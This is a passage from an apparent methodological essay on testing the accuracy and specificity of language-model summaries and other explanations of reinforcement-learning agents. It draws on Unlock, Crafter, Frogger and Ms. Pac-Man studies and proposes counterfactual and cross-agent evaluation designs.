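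To test whether the language model's score depended on prior knowledge, Kim and colleagues removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the classifiers. FAX's score stayed at 0.71. The score of the language model without tools fell to 0.60 according to the results table but 0.68 according to the text, and the table's figures for the three datasets average 0.63. On the diabetes data, its score rose from 0.71 to 0.79 even though glucose had been removed. The experiment supports the idea that prior knowledge inflated the original score, but it does not measure by how much.

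All of these explanations concern a single decision, whereas a summary describes the whole policy. A test in one state can refute a claim that the agent always does something, but it provides little evidence about what the agent usually does. To test a summary, the evaluator would repeat each edit in a random sample of situations and report the share in which the agent responds as claimed. Edits can also test what an agent can see, for example by placing the key just outside its supposed field of view.

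### Situations the agent would never meet

A policy network produces an action for any input in the right format, including inputs that could never occur in the game. One question in CRAFTER-XAI-Bench is whether the agent would craft a wooden pickaxe again if it disappeared from the inventory. Tools in Crafter do not wear out, so an agent that has made a pickaxe always has one. The policies also see a list of past achievements, which would still include making the pickaxe after it was removed from the inventory. The policy's response to this impossible input may have no connection with how the agent behaves in the game.

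Kim and colleagues call a result inconclusive when the test state is impossible. That seems right for a state that contradicts the environment's rules, such as a MiniGrid agent standing inside a wall. But excluding every unfamiliar state would also rule out moving the coin in CoinRun, a test designed to put the coin where it never appeared in training. The moved coin is still a possible state because CoinRun can run normally with the coin anywhere. Likewise, an Unlock room with two keys is unfamiliar but follows all the rules of MiniGrid.

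An evaluator should report results separately for edits that could occur in ordinary episodes, such as moving the only key to another free tile, and for edits that are possible but would not occur in them. A summary can fail on the second kind and still be useful. "It seeks the coin" was false as a claim about the agent's goal, but it described the agent's actions in ordinary levels very well. Someone who will use the agent only in those levels can rely on it, unless they plan to move the coin. If the agent hesitates between two keys, "turns towards the nearest key" is neither right nor wrong about ordinary rooms, because training never gave the agent a reason to choose.

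Editing the situation can also mislead the evaluator when the agent has memory. Suppose the agent sees a key at step 10 and turns away, and the evaluator deletes the key at step 30. The agent may still go to where it saw the key, and the evaluator would then wrongly conclude that the key had no influence. Atrey and colleagues caution that their method would not work well for repeated edits on agents with memory.

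One solution is to edit the room before the episode begins and let the agent play from the start, although it may then never reach the situation being tested. Alternatively, the evaluator can replay the first 30 recorded actions in the edited room, so that the agent's memory contains observations of that room, and then let the agent choose its own actions. This works only if the recorded actions are still possible after the edit. The Unlock agents and the three Crafter policies choose each action from the current observation alone, so an evaluator can edit their situation at any step.

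### Longer stretches of behaviour

Many claims in a summary are about consequences over time, such as the claim that an agent turns early to save steps. An evaluator can test them by changing what the agent does for a while and simulating the rest of the episode. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this in response to questions in ordinary language. In the paper, the agent controls two pumps that feed four connected water tanks. A user can ask what would happen if one pump stayed at a fixed voltage for a certain time, if the agent behaved more conservatively, or if a simple on-off controller took over. The system simulates the alternative and compares its water levels and rewards with the original agent's.

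To turn a word such as "conservative" into numbers, the system uses the formula

new actionₜ = new actionₜ₋₁ + α (original actionₜ − new actionₜ₋₁)

With α = 0.3, each action moves only 30% of the way from the previous one towards the agent's original choice, so the pumps change more slowly. Values of α above 1 exaggerate the changes and count as aggressive. An evaluator could use the same formula to define "cautious" or "aggressive" in a summary before testing the summary.

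In one example, the water level in a tank at first moved away from its target. Taking the opposite action to the agent's removed this problem but made the same problem worse in another tank, and control deteriorated overall. This supports the claim that the agent's behaviour was better than the alternative, but it does not show that the agent acted for that reason, because a behaviour can be useful whatever produced it. However, if forcing an Unlock agent to walk forward before turning makes its episodes shorter, the claim that it turns early to save steps is wrong.

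With GPT-4.1 and a few examples in the prompt, *TalkToAgent* matched 97.5% of questions to the right type of analysis. That figure measures how well the system interprets questions. The accuracy of its explanations is unknown because the researchers discuss only selected examples.

Other claims are about how the agent came to behave as it does, for instance that it brakes at a junction because it once left the road there. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) tested such claims by editing the training record instead of the state. The agent learned to drive in the CARLA simulator and stored a separate value for each action in each of a limited number of situations, so the researchers could repeat its training calculations exactly with selected experiences left out. On the full route, the trained agent reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions. When they left out the bad experiences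 from the last part of training, such as collisions and leaving the road, it reached the goal from none. Removing only the penalties had the same result.

They then looked at 47 decisions shortly before one of the altered agents failed, where the trained agent would have acted differently. In 46 cases, removing or neutralising a small group of bad experiences made the trained agent choose the failing action, and in 25 cases a single experience was enough. For example, at one junction the trained agent steered left and braked, while an altered agent drove straight on and left the road. In training episode 435, driving straight on from there had led off the road. Without that experience, the trained agent would have driven straight on as well.

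This evidence about causes is unusually exact, but it covers less of the agent's normal driving than it may seem. The situations came from the failing agents' routes, so the trained agent passed through them in only 38 of 140 cases. Many choices on the full route were also near ties, which a small change can reverse. When Irfan and colleagues let the trained agent take over at the decision they had explained, it reached the goal in only three of nine runs. In the other six, the decision came too late because the car was already too close to leaving the road. Without the experiences that explained the decision, the agent failed in all nine runs, so those experiences did matter.

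The exact calculation works only for agents that keep a separate value for each situation. In a neural network, a single experience can change the response to many situations. Irfan and colleagues expect that researchers would have to estimate the experience's influence and check those estimates.

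## Comparing summaries of agents that differ in skill or field of view

An evaluator can also change the agent instead of the situation. If two agents differ in a known way, such as how far they can see, their summaries should reflect that difference. Comparing the summaries therefore tests whether each one is specific to its agent.

### Claims that fit every agent

Admoni and colleagues' summaries of both trained Unlock agents mention the influence of the immediate field of vision, probably because the prompt includes the phrase "considering it may not see the entire grid". This wording makes a model likely to describe any agent's vision as limited, whatever the size of its window.

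The two Crafter summaries also both list "Predictable Behavior" as an insight, one about the trained agent and the other about the random agent. Here too, the prompt included a question about how predictable the agent is. But the random agent chooses uniformly among 17 actions, so a reader can expect to predict at most about 6% of them. The phrase may instead refer to the random agent's results being predictably poor, which is a different and more accurate claim.

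Other claims fit every competent agent because they restate the rules of the task. According to its summary, the agent in Red-Blue Doors prioritises opening the red door before the blue one. Opening the blue door first ends the episode without a reward, so every agent that succeeds opens the red door first. A model could write this claim without reading any episodes.

The agent may break this rule fairly often. It succeeded in 88% of episodes, with a mean return of 0.70 and a mean length of 17.06 steps. If the step limit was 70, as in Unlock, successful episodes averaged about 16 steps and failed ones about 26. Many failures must then have ended well before the limit, which happens only when the agent opens the blue door first.

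### A key that only one agent can see

To test the claim about vision, the evaluator needs a key that only one of the agents can see. A MiniGrid agent stands in the middle of the back row of its window. With a 3 × 3 window, it sees two tiles ahead and one to each side. With a 7 × 7 window, it sees six tiles ahead and three to each side.

The goal-directed agent's window is 7 × 7 in one version of the paper and 11 × 11 in the other, but this may make no difference. The standard Unlock room has only 4 × 4 free tiles, so a 7 × 7 window already takes in every tile beside and ahead of the agent. The narrower window also fits another detail in the 2025 appendix, which gives the length of the policy's input as 2,835 numbers. MiniGrid's usual encoding of the task description takes up 2,688 of these, leaving 147, or 7 × 7 × 3. (The figure could also describe the agents in the other tasks.)

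Suppose the key is one tile ahead of the agent and two to the left, and the evaluator then moves it to the row behind the agent. The short-sighted agent cannot see the key in either position, so its observation does not change. Because the policy has no memory, its action probabilities must also stay exactly the same. If they change, the evaluator has set up the test incorrectly. The goal-directed agent sees the key only in the first position, so its probabilities can change.

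The evaluator can measure the change across all actions at once:

Change = ½ Σₐ | π(a | s) − π(a | s′) |

Here s is the situation with the key to the agent's left and s′ the one with the key behind it. The result is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if the agent switches completely to other actions. Suppose the goal-directed agent moves forward with probability 70%, turns left with 25% and turns right with 5% when it sees the key to its left. When the key is behind it, the figures are 20%, 60% and 20%. The change is then 0.5. Using all the actions avoids having to decide in advance whether an agent that notices the key should turn towards it or walk forward first.

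A policy may not use all of a wide window. If the change were close to 0 in most rooms, the goal-directed agent would be reacting only to nearby objects despite its wide view, and the same sentence would be right for both agents. The evaluator can find how much of the window the policy uses by moving the key further away one tile at a time and recording where the effect disappears.

The goal-directed summary wrongly states that the agent has to move closer to distant objects to detect them. This statement is true of the short-sighted agent, which cannot see a key three tiles ahead until it takes a step, so a reader who relied on it to decide which agent the summary describes would choose the wrong one.

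### Random agents as a known answer

For most trained agents, nobody has a complete and correct description to compare with the summary, but an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random is fully described by that rule. Readers can use the rule to calculate how often the agent should take a given action and compare the result with the summary, even without the logs.

The random Unlock agent's summary mostly passes this test, since it describes the behaviour as unstructured, but it also includes the claim that the agent "frequently toggles doors multiple times". In the standard room, a random agent faces the door in roughly one step out of 40 and toggles in one step out of six. That comes to about 0.3 toggles at the door in a 70-step episode, so the agent can toggle the door more than once in at most about one episode in seven. Most of its toggles happen in front of a wall or an empty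 tile. The captions may have contained many "toggle" actions that the model misinterpreted as aimed at the door.

The random Crafter agent's summary makes a similar claim, that the agent's episodes have high frequencies of "noop" (do nothing) actions. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021), which introduced Crafter, lists noop as one of 17 actions, so a random agent should choose it about 5.9% of the time. If the five recorded episodes were of average length, they contain roughly 820 steps, and the expected number of noops is 48. 95% of such samples would contain between 35 and 62 noops, so chance cannot explain a high frequency.

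Sleep is a possible explanation, because a sleeping player cannot act. In the game's source code (Hafner, 2021), the player's energy drops by one point after 31 steps awake. A random agent then takes about 17 steps on average to choose the sleep action and about 12 steps asleep to recover the point, so it spends roughly a fifth of a long episode asleep. But while the player sleeps, the code replaces the chosen action with "sleep", not "noop". A log of chosen actions would therefore still contain about 6% noops, and a log of executed actions would contain many sleep actions instead.

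Sleep could explain the claim only if the captioner recorded sleeping steps as "noop", which would raise the share of "noop" steps to about a quarter. This seems unlikely, because Admoni and colleagues describe a captioner that simply translates Crafter's actions into text. The model more likely mistook actions that had no effect for inaction. Ten of the 17 actions place objects or make tools and have no effect without the right materials, so a random agent often stands still while choosing actions other than "noop". The summary's claim about repeated failed attempts at crafting is correct for the same reason.

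Hafner's results can also be used to check the claim that the random agent "reliably unlocks" waking up and collecting a sapling. In Hafner's experiments, random agents woke up after sleeping in 93.6% of episodes but collected a sapling in only 50.2%, so "reliably" is accurate only for waking up. The two random agents are comparable, since Hafner's rates for all 22 achievements add up to an average of 2.28 per episode and Admoni and colleagues measured 2.29. With only five episodes in the buffer, there was a 19% chance of seeing a sapling collected in at least four of them, which could have made it look reliable.

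A completely random agent is easy to identify because it fails at the task. An evaluator can make a harder test by replacing a set share of a trained agent's actions with random ones, such as 0%, 10%, 30% and 60%. The prompt will probably lead every summary to mention randomness, so the test is whether the summaries rank the four agents correctly by how random their actions are.

### Scoring every summary against every agent

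These comparisons concern single claims. To measure how specific a whole summary is to its agent, the evaluator can test each summary on every agent. A reader uses summary i to predict the actions of agent j in held-out episodes, and the evaluator records the gain in bits over predictions made from the environment description alone. All the numbers in the table below are invented.

| Summary | Goal-directed agent | Short-sighted agent | Random agent |
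|---|---|---|---|
| Of the goal-directed agent | +0.30 | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| Of the short-sighted agent | +0.20 | +0.26 | −0.20 |
| Of the random agent | −1.00 | −0.70 | +0.90 |

The diagonal entries, which pair each summary with its own agent, average +0.49 bits per step, and the other six average −0.33. Most of the 0.82-bit difference comes from the random agent, so it may overstate how specific the summaries are. A reader who expects random behaviour will predict a competent agent badly, and vice versa.

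Looking at each pair of agents separately shows this. If Mᵢⱼ is the gain when a reader uses summary i to predict agent j, the specificity for a pair is

Dᵢⱼ = ½ [ (Mᵢᵢ + Mⱼⱼ) − (Mᵢⱼ + Mⱼᵢ) ]

For the goal-directed and short-sighted agents, this is ½ [(0.30 + 0.26) − (0.10 + 0.20)], or 0.13. For the two pairs that include the random agent, it is 1.30 and 1.03. The summaries of the two trained agents are therefore much less distinctive than the overall figure of 0.82 suggests. The goal-directed agent's own summary adds only 0.10 bits more than the short-sighted agent's summary, which means that much of its value comes from information that applies to both agents.

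Some agents are easier to predict than others whatever the summary, so comparing only the entries in one row would be misleading. A detailed, well-written summary may also improve predictions of every agent. The formula cancels both effects because each agent and each summary appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

D can be positive even when the summaries are inaccurate. If both summaries lower the reader's score by 0.2 bits on their own agent and by 0.6 bits on the other, D is 0.4, but readers would do better without either text. The diagonal entries should therefore also be positive. Accurate summaries can also have a low D if the two agents behave alike in the tested situations.

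The evaluator has to keep other clues away from the reader. The environment description should not include the size of the agent's field of view, because the reader could then predict the effects of a limited view without the summary. The summaries should also omit the agents' names, since a label such as "random agent" would reveal the answer.

### Two summaries of the same agent

Two summaries of the same agent can differ because the model's wording varies and the recorded episodes differ. SySLLM generates ten candidate summaries, but all from the same 50 episodes, so comparing them would not show how much the choice of episodes matters. To measure this, the evaluator can record 100 episodes of one agent, split them at random into two sets of 50, and have the model summarise each set.

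Suppose the second summary of the goal-directed agent improves the reader's predictions by 0.15 bits instead of 0.30. The two texts then differ by 0.15 bits even though they describe the same agent. A specificity of 0.13 between the goal-directed and short-sighted agents could easily be due to the same kind of variation.

Repeating this gives a simple significance test. The evaluator collects several summaries of each agent, calculates D, then recalculates it for every other way of dividing the texts between the two agents. With two summaries per agent there are only six divisions, so even a perfect result has a one-in-six chance of arising by luck. With five per agent there are 252 divisions, and the chance falls to 0.4%.

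The comparison is also useful for checking single claims. If the goal-directed agent usually searches to the left according to one summary and to the right according to the other, at least one summary is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because an error from the prompt or the captioner would probably appear in both.

The evaluator should also vary the number of episodes given to the model, for example 0, 5, 50 and 500. With no episodes, the model has only the task description, so any differences between its summaries of different agents are accidental. Specificity should rise with more episodes. If it is no higher with 50 episodes than with none, the summaries mostly describe the task rather than the agent.

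More episodes could also make the summaries less specific, because SySLLM summarises long records in stages and can lose distinctive details at each one. If specificity peaks at 50 episodes and falls at 500, the combining step is the first thing to check.

For future work, Admoni and colleagues suggest comparative summaries, in which a model would contrast different policies directly. These would probably be more specific, because the model could look for differences instead of describing each agent alone. But a model asked for differences may also invent them. Giving it two sets of episodes from the same agent, without telling it that they are from the same agent, would show how often that happens.

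### Matching summaries to videos

Admoni and colleagues tested specificity in the second part of their user study. Participants received a summary of an Unlock agent and had to choose the matching agent from three videos of about 20 seconds each. They did this once each for the goal-directed, random and short-sighted agents. About half of the 192 participants received SySLLM text summaries, and the others received HIGHLIGHTS video summaries. Participants who matched all three correctly earned an extra £1.

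For all three agents, both groups did better than the one in three expected from guessing. The differences between text and video were not statistically significant (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). The study therefore provides no evidence that the text most participants preferred helped them more than the video did.

The result also does not show that text and video are equally good. For the goal-directed agent, the odds ratio was 0.58, so the odds of a correct answer were presumably lower with text. The published test result implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.6, which means text could be much worse than video or somewhat better. The introduction to the 2026 paper nevertheless describes participants as performing "equally well or better" with text.

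For the short-sighted agent, participants with the text were significantly more confident in their answers (p = 0.0008) but not significantly more accurate. Reading about a strategy may make people feel that they recognise it in a video even when they do not.

One of the three questions may have been easier because it was about the agent whose video and summaries the participant had already seen in the preference task. Unless the researchers prepared a new summary for this question, participants could have remembered which agent the summary described. They may also have answered by elimination if the same three agents appeared each time.

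Everyone who was given text summaries read the same three, so recruiting more participants would make the results for those summaries more precise but would not show how well SySLLM works in general. Showing that would require summaries of more agents and from several runs of the system.

### Agents with equal returns

A bigger problem is that the three Unlock agents differ so much in skill that participants can tell them apart without understanding their strategies. If a video runs at five steps a second, 20 seconds of the goal-directed agent will show about five opened doors, while the short-sighted agent will open about two and the random agent none. A participant could match the summaries to the videos with three short notes: "opens the door quickly", "opens the door slowly" and "almost never opens the door".

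These notes would make a good control. If participants match them to the videos as accurately as they match full summaries, the longer texts add nothing that this test can measure. The evaluator can also delete success rates, step counts and words such as "efficient" from the full summaries. Indirect clues would remain, because a description of an agent that picks up keys and drops them again implies it is not very successful.

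It is better to compare agents with similar returns, so that differences in skill are not mistaken for effects of field of view. The evaluator could save copies of the wide-window agent during training and choose one whose average return is about as low as the narrow-window agent's. An early copy may be clumsy in its own way, so it would be sensible to use several from different training runs.

In Unlock, the evaluator can also create a matched pair without any training, by giving the policy a left-to-right mirror image of what the agent sees and swapping the left and right turns in its output. In any room, this new agent behaves exactly as the original would in the mirrored room, except that left and right are swapped. Since every room is as likely to occur as its mirror image, the two agents have the same expected return, success rate and episode length. They differ only in their left and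 right habits, which are reversed.

The published summary of the goal-directed agent doesn't mention a preference for one side, so it fits that agent and its mirrored version equally well. The short-sighted agent's summary describes a "right-wall method", so the summary of its mirrored version should describe a left-wall method. If that summary also describes a right-wall method, the phrase probably came from the language model's background knowledge about mazes.

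### When seeing further makes an agent worse

In Unlock, the agent with the wider window is also more successful, so a model could infer the wider window from the better results. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, built a set of agents for which this inference fails. The agents played Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road without being hit by a car, then cross a river by jumping on logs.

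The optimised agent could see cars at a moderate distance, and the high-vision agent could see more than twice as far. The fear-water agent had the same vision as the optimised one, but during training it received a penalty of 10,000 instead of 200 for falling into the river. The table covers 2,000 test games per agent. An agent loses a life if it falls into the river, is hit by a car or runs out of moves.

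| Agent | Range of sideways vision | Mean level reached | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost by running out of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 60 pixels | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | 140 pixels | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fear-water | 60 pixels | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

The high-vision agent reached lower levels than the optimised agent, mostly because it was too cautious and ran out of moves. It observes only the type of object in each of four directions, not the distance. With a longer range, it sees "car" more often but cannot tell whether the car is close enough to matter. A model that inferred vision from performance would wrongly conclude that the optimised agent sees farther. This is also a reason to doubt the goal-directed Unlock summary's closing suggestion that a wider field of vision could improve performance.

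Sequeira and Gervasio made short video summaries of the agents in 11 ways, for example by selecting frequent situations, rare situations, or moments when the agent expected little future reward. Each participant saw six of the 11 kinds, with videos of all three agents side by side. Participants judged where each agent spent its time, where it needed practice, whether it could reach advanced levels, and how much help it needed. The researchers analysed the answers of 77 people and compared them with the test games.

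No kind of summary gave a correct picture of all three agents. The table shows how far participants' comparisons of the agents were from the agents' actual results, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

| Situations in the video | Error about levels reached | Error about help needed |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
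| Low expected reward | 0.51 | 0.53 |

The exact values depend on how the researchers converted ratings into probabilities, but videos of frequent situations clearly helped participants judge how far the agents could get, and videos of rare situations helped them judge which agents needed help. Neither kind helped with the other question, while a mixture worked well for both. Participants' confidence did not differ significantly between the kinds of summary at the researchers' 1% threshold, so the misleading videos did not make them noticeably more cautious.

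These were videos, but the result matters for text too, because a written summary also depends on which episodes the summariser reads. An evaluator comparing two agents should select their episodes in the same way. Otherwise, if one agent's summary is based on typical episodes and the other's on failures, the summaries could differ because of the selection rather than the policies.

The results for the fear-water agent show that the answer key can also be wrong. Sequeira and Gervasio point out that this agent's real weakness was the river, which it refused to enter. But they measured the need for practice by counting deaths in each region, and the agent never died in the river, so anyone who correctly answered that it needed practice there was marked wrong. This may partly explain why participants' answers about this agent's need for practice disagreed with the answer key for all 11 kinds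 of summary.

### Agents with different goals

Agents can also differ in their goals. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. One was rewarded for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive. The fourth was penalised for every step it stayed alive, so it learned to die quickly.

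The researchers then showed 100 people a situation from the game with an explanation of the agent's behaviour and asked which of the four goals the agent had. Each participant answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The last column shows participants' average rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the explanation helped them understand the agent's goal.

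| Explanation | Goal identified | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Text describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Even with videos, viewers often could not tell apart agents with similar behaviour. When the agent's goal was to eat dots, viewers gave energy pills and ghosts as the goal in 46 out of 100 answers, and the correct goal in only 41.

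With explanations based on expected rewards, participants identified the agent whose goal was to die 50.5% of the time, but averaged only about 30% for the other three agents. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from the minus sign alone. An average over all four goals would hide this shortcut, which is similar to recognising the random Unlock agent by its failures.

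Participants' guessing habits also affected the results. When given the text describing the next action, they identified the survival goal 46.5% of the time. But they chose survival in 144 of their 400 answers, so they would have been right about 36% of the time for that goal even if they had ignored the explanation. An evaluator should therefore compare the accuracy for each agent with how often participants chose that agent overall.

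All four explanations concern a single moment, but a policy summary covers many episodes, so it should make the goal easier to identify. The same design would work for summaries of the three Crafter policies that Kim and colleagues trained with different rewards. A reader would receive one summary and a list of the possible rewards, but not the agent's results, and would have to choose the reward used to train the agent.

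Participants' impressions were a poor guide to their accuracy. With the text about the next action, answers given with high confidence were correct only 20.8% of the time, no better than guessing. Towers and colleagues also found no correlation between accuracy and ratings of how easy or understandable an explanation was. Participants rated the text about the next action almost as highly for understanding as the videos, but identified the goal only about half as often with it.
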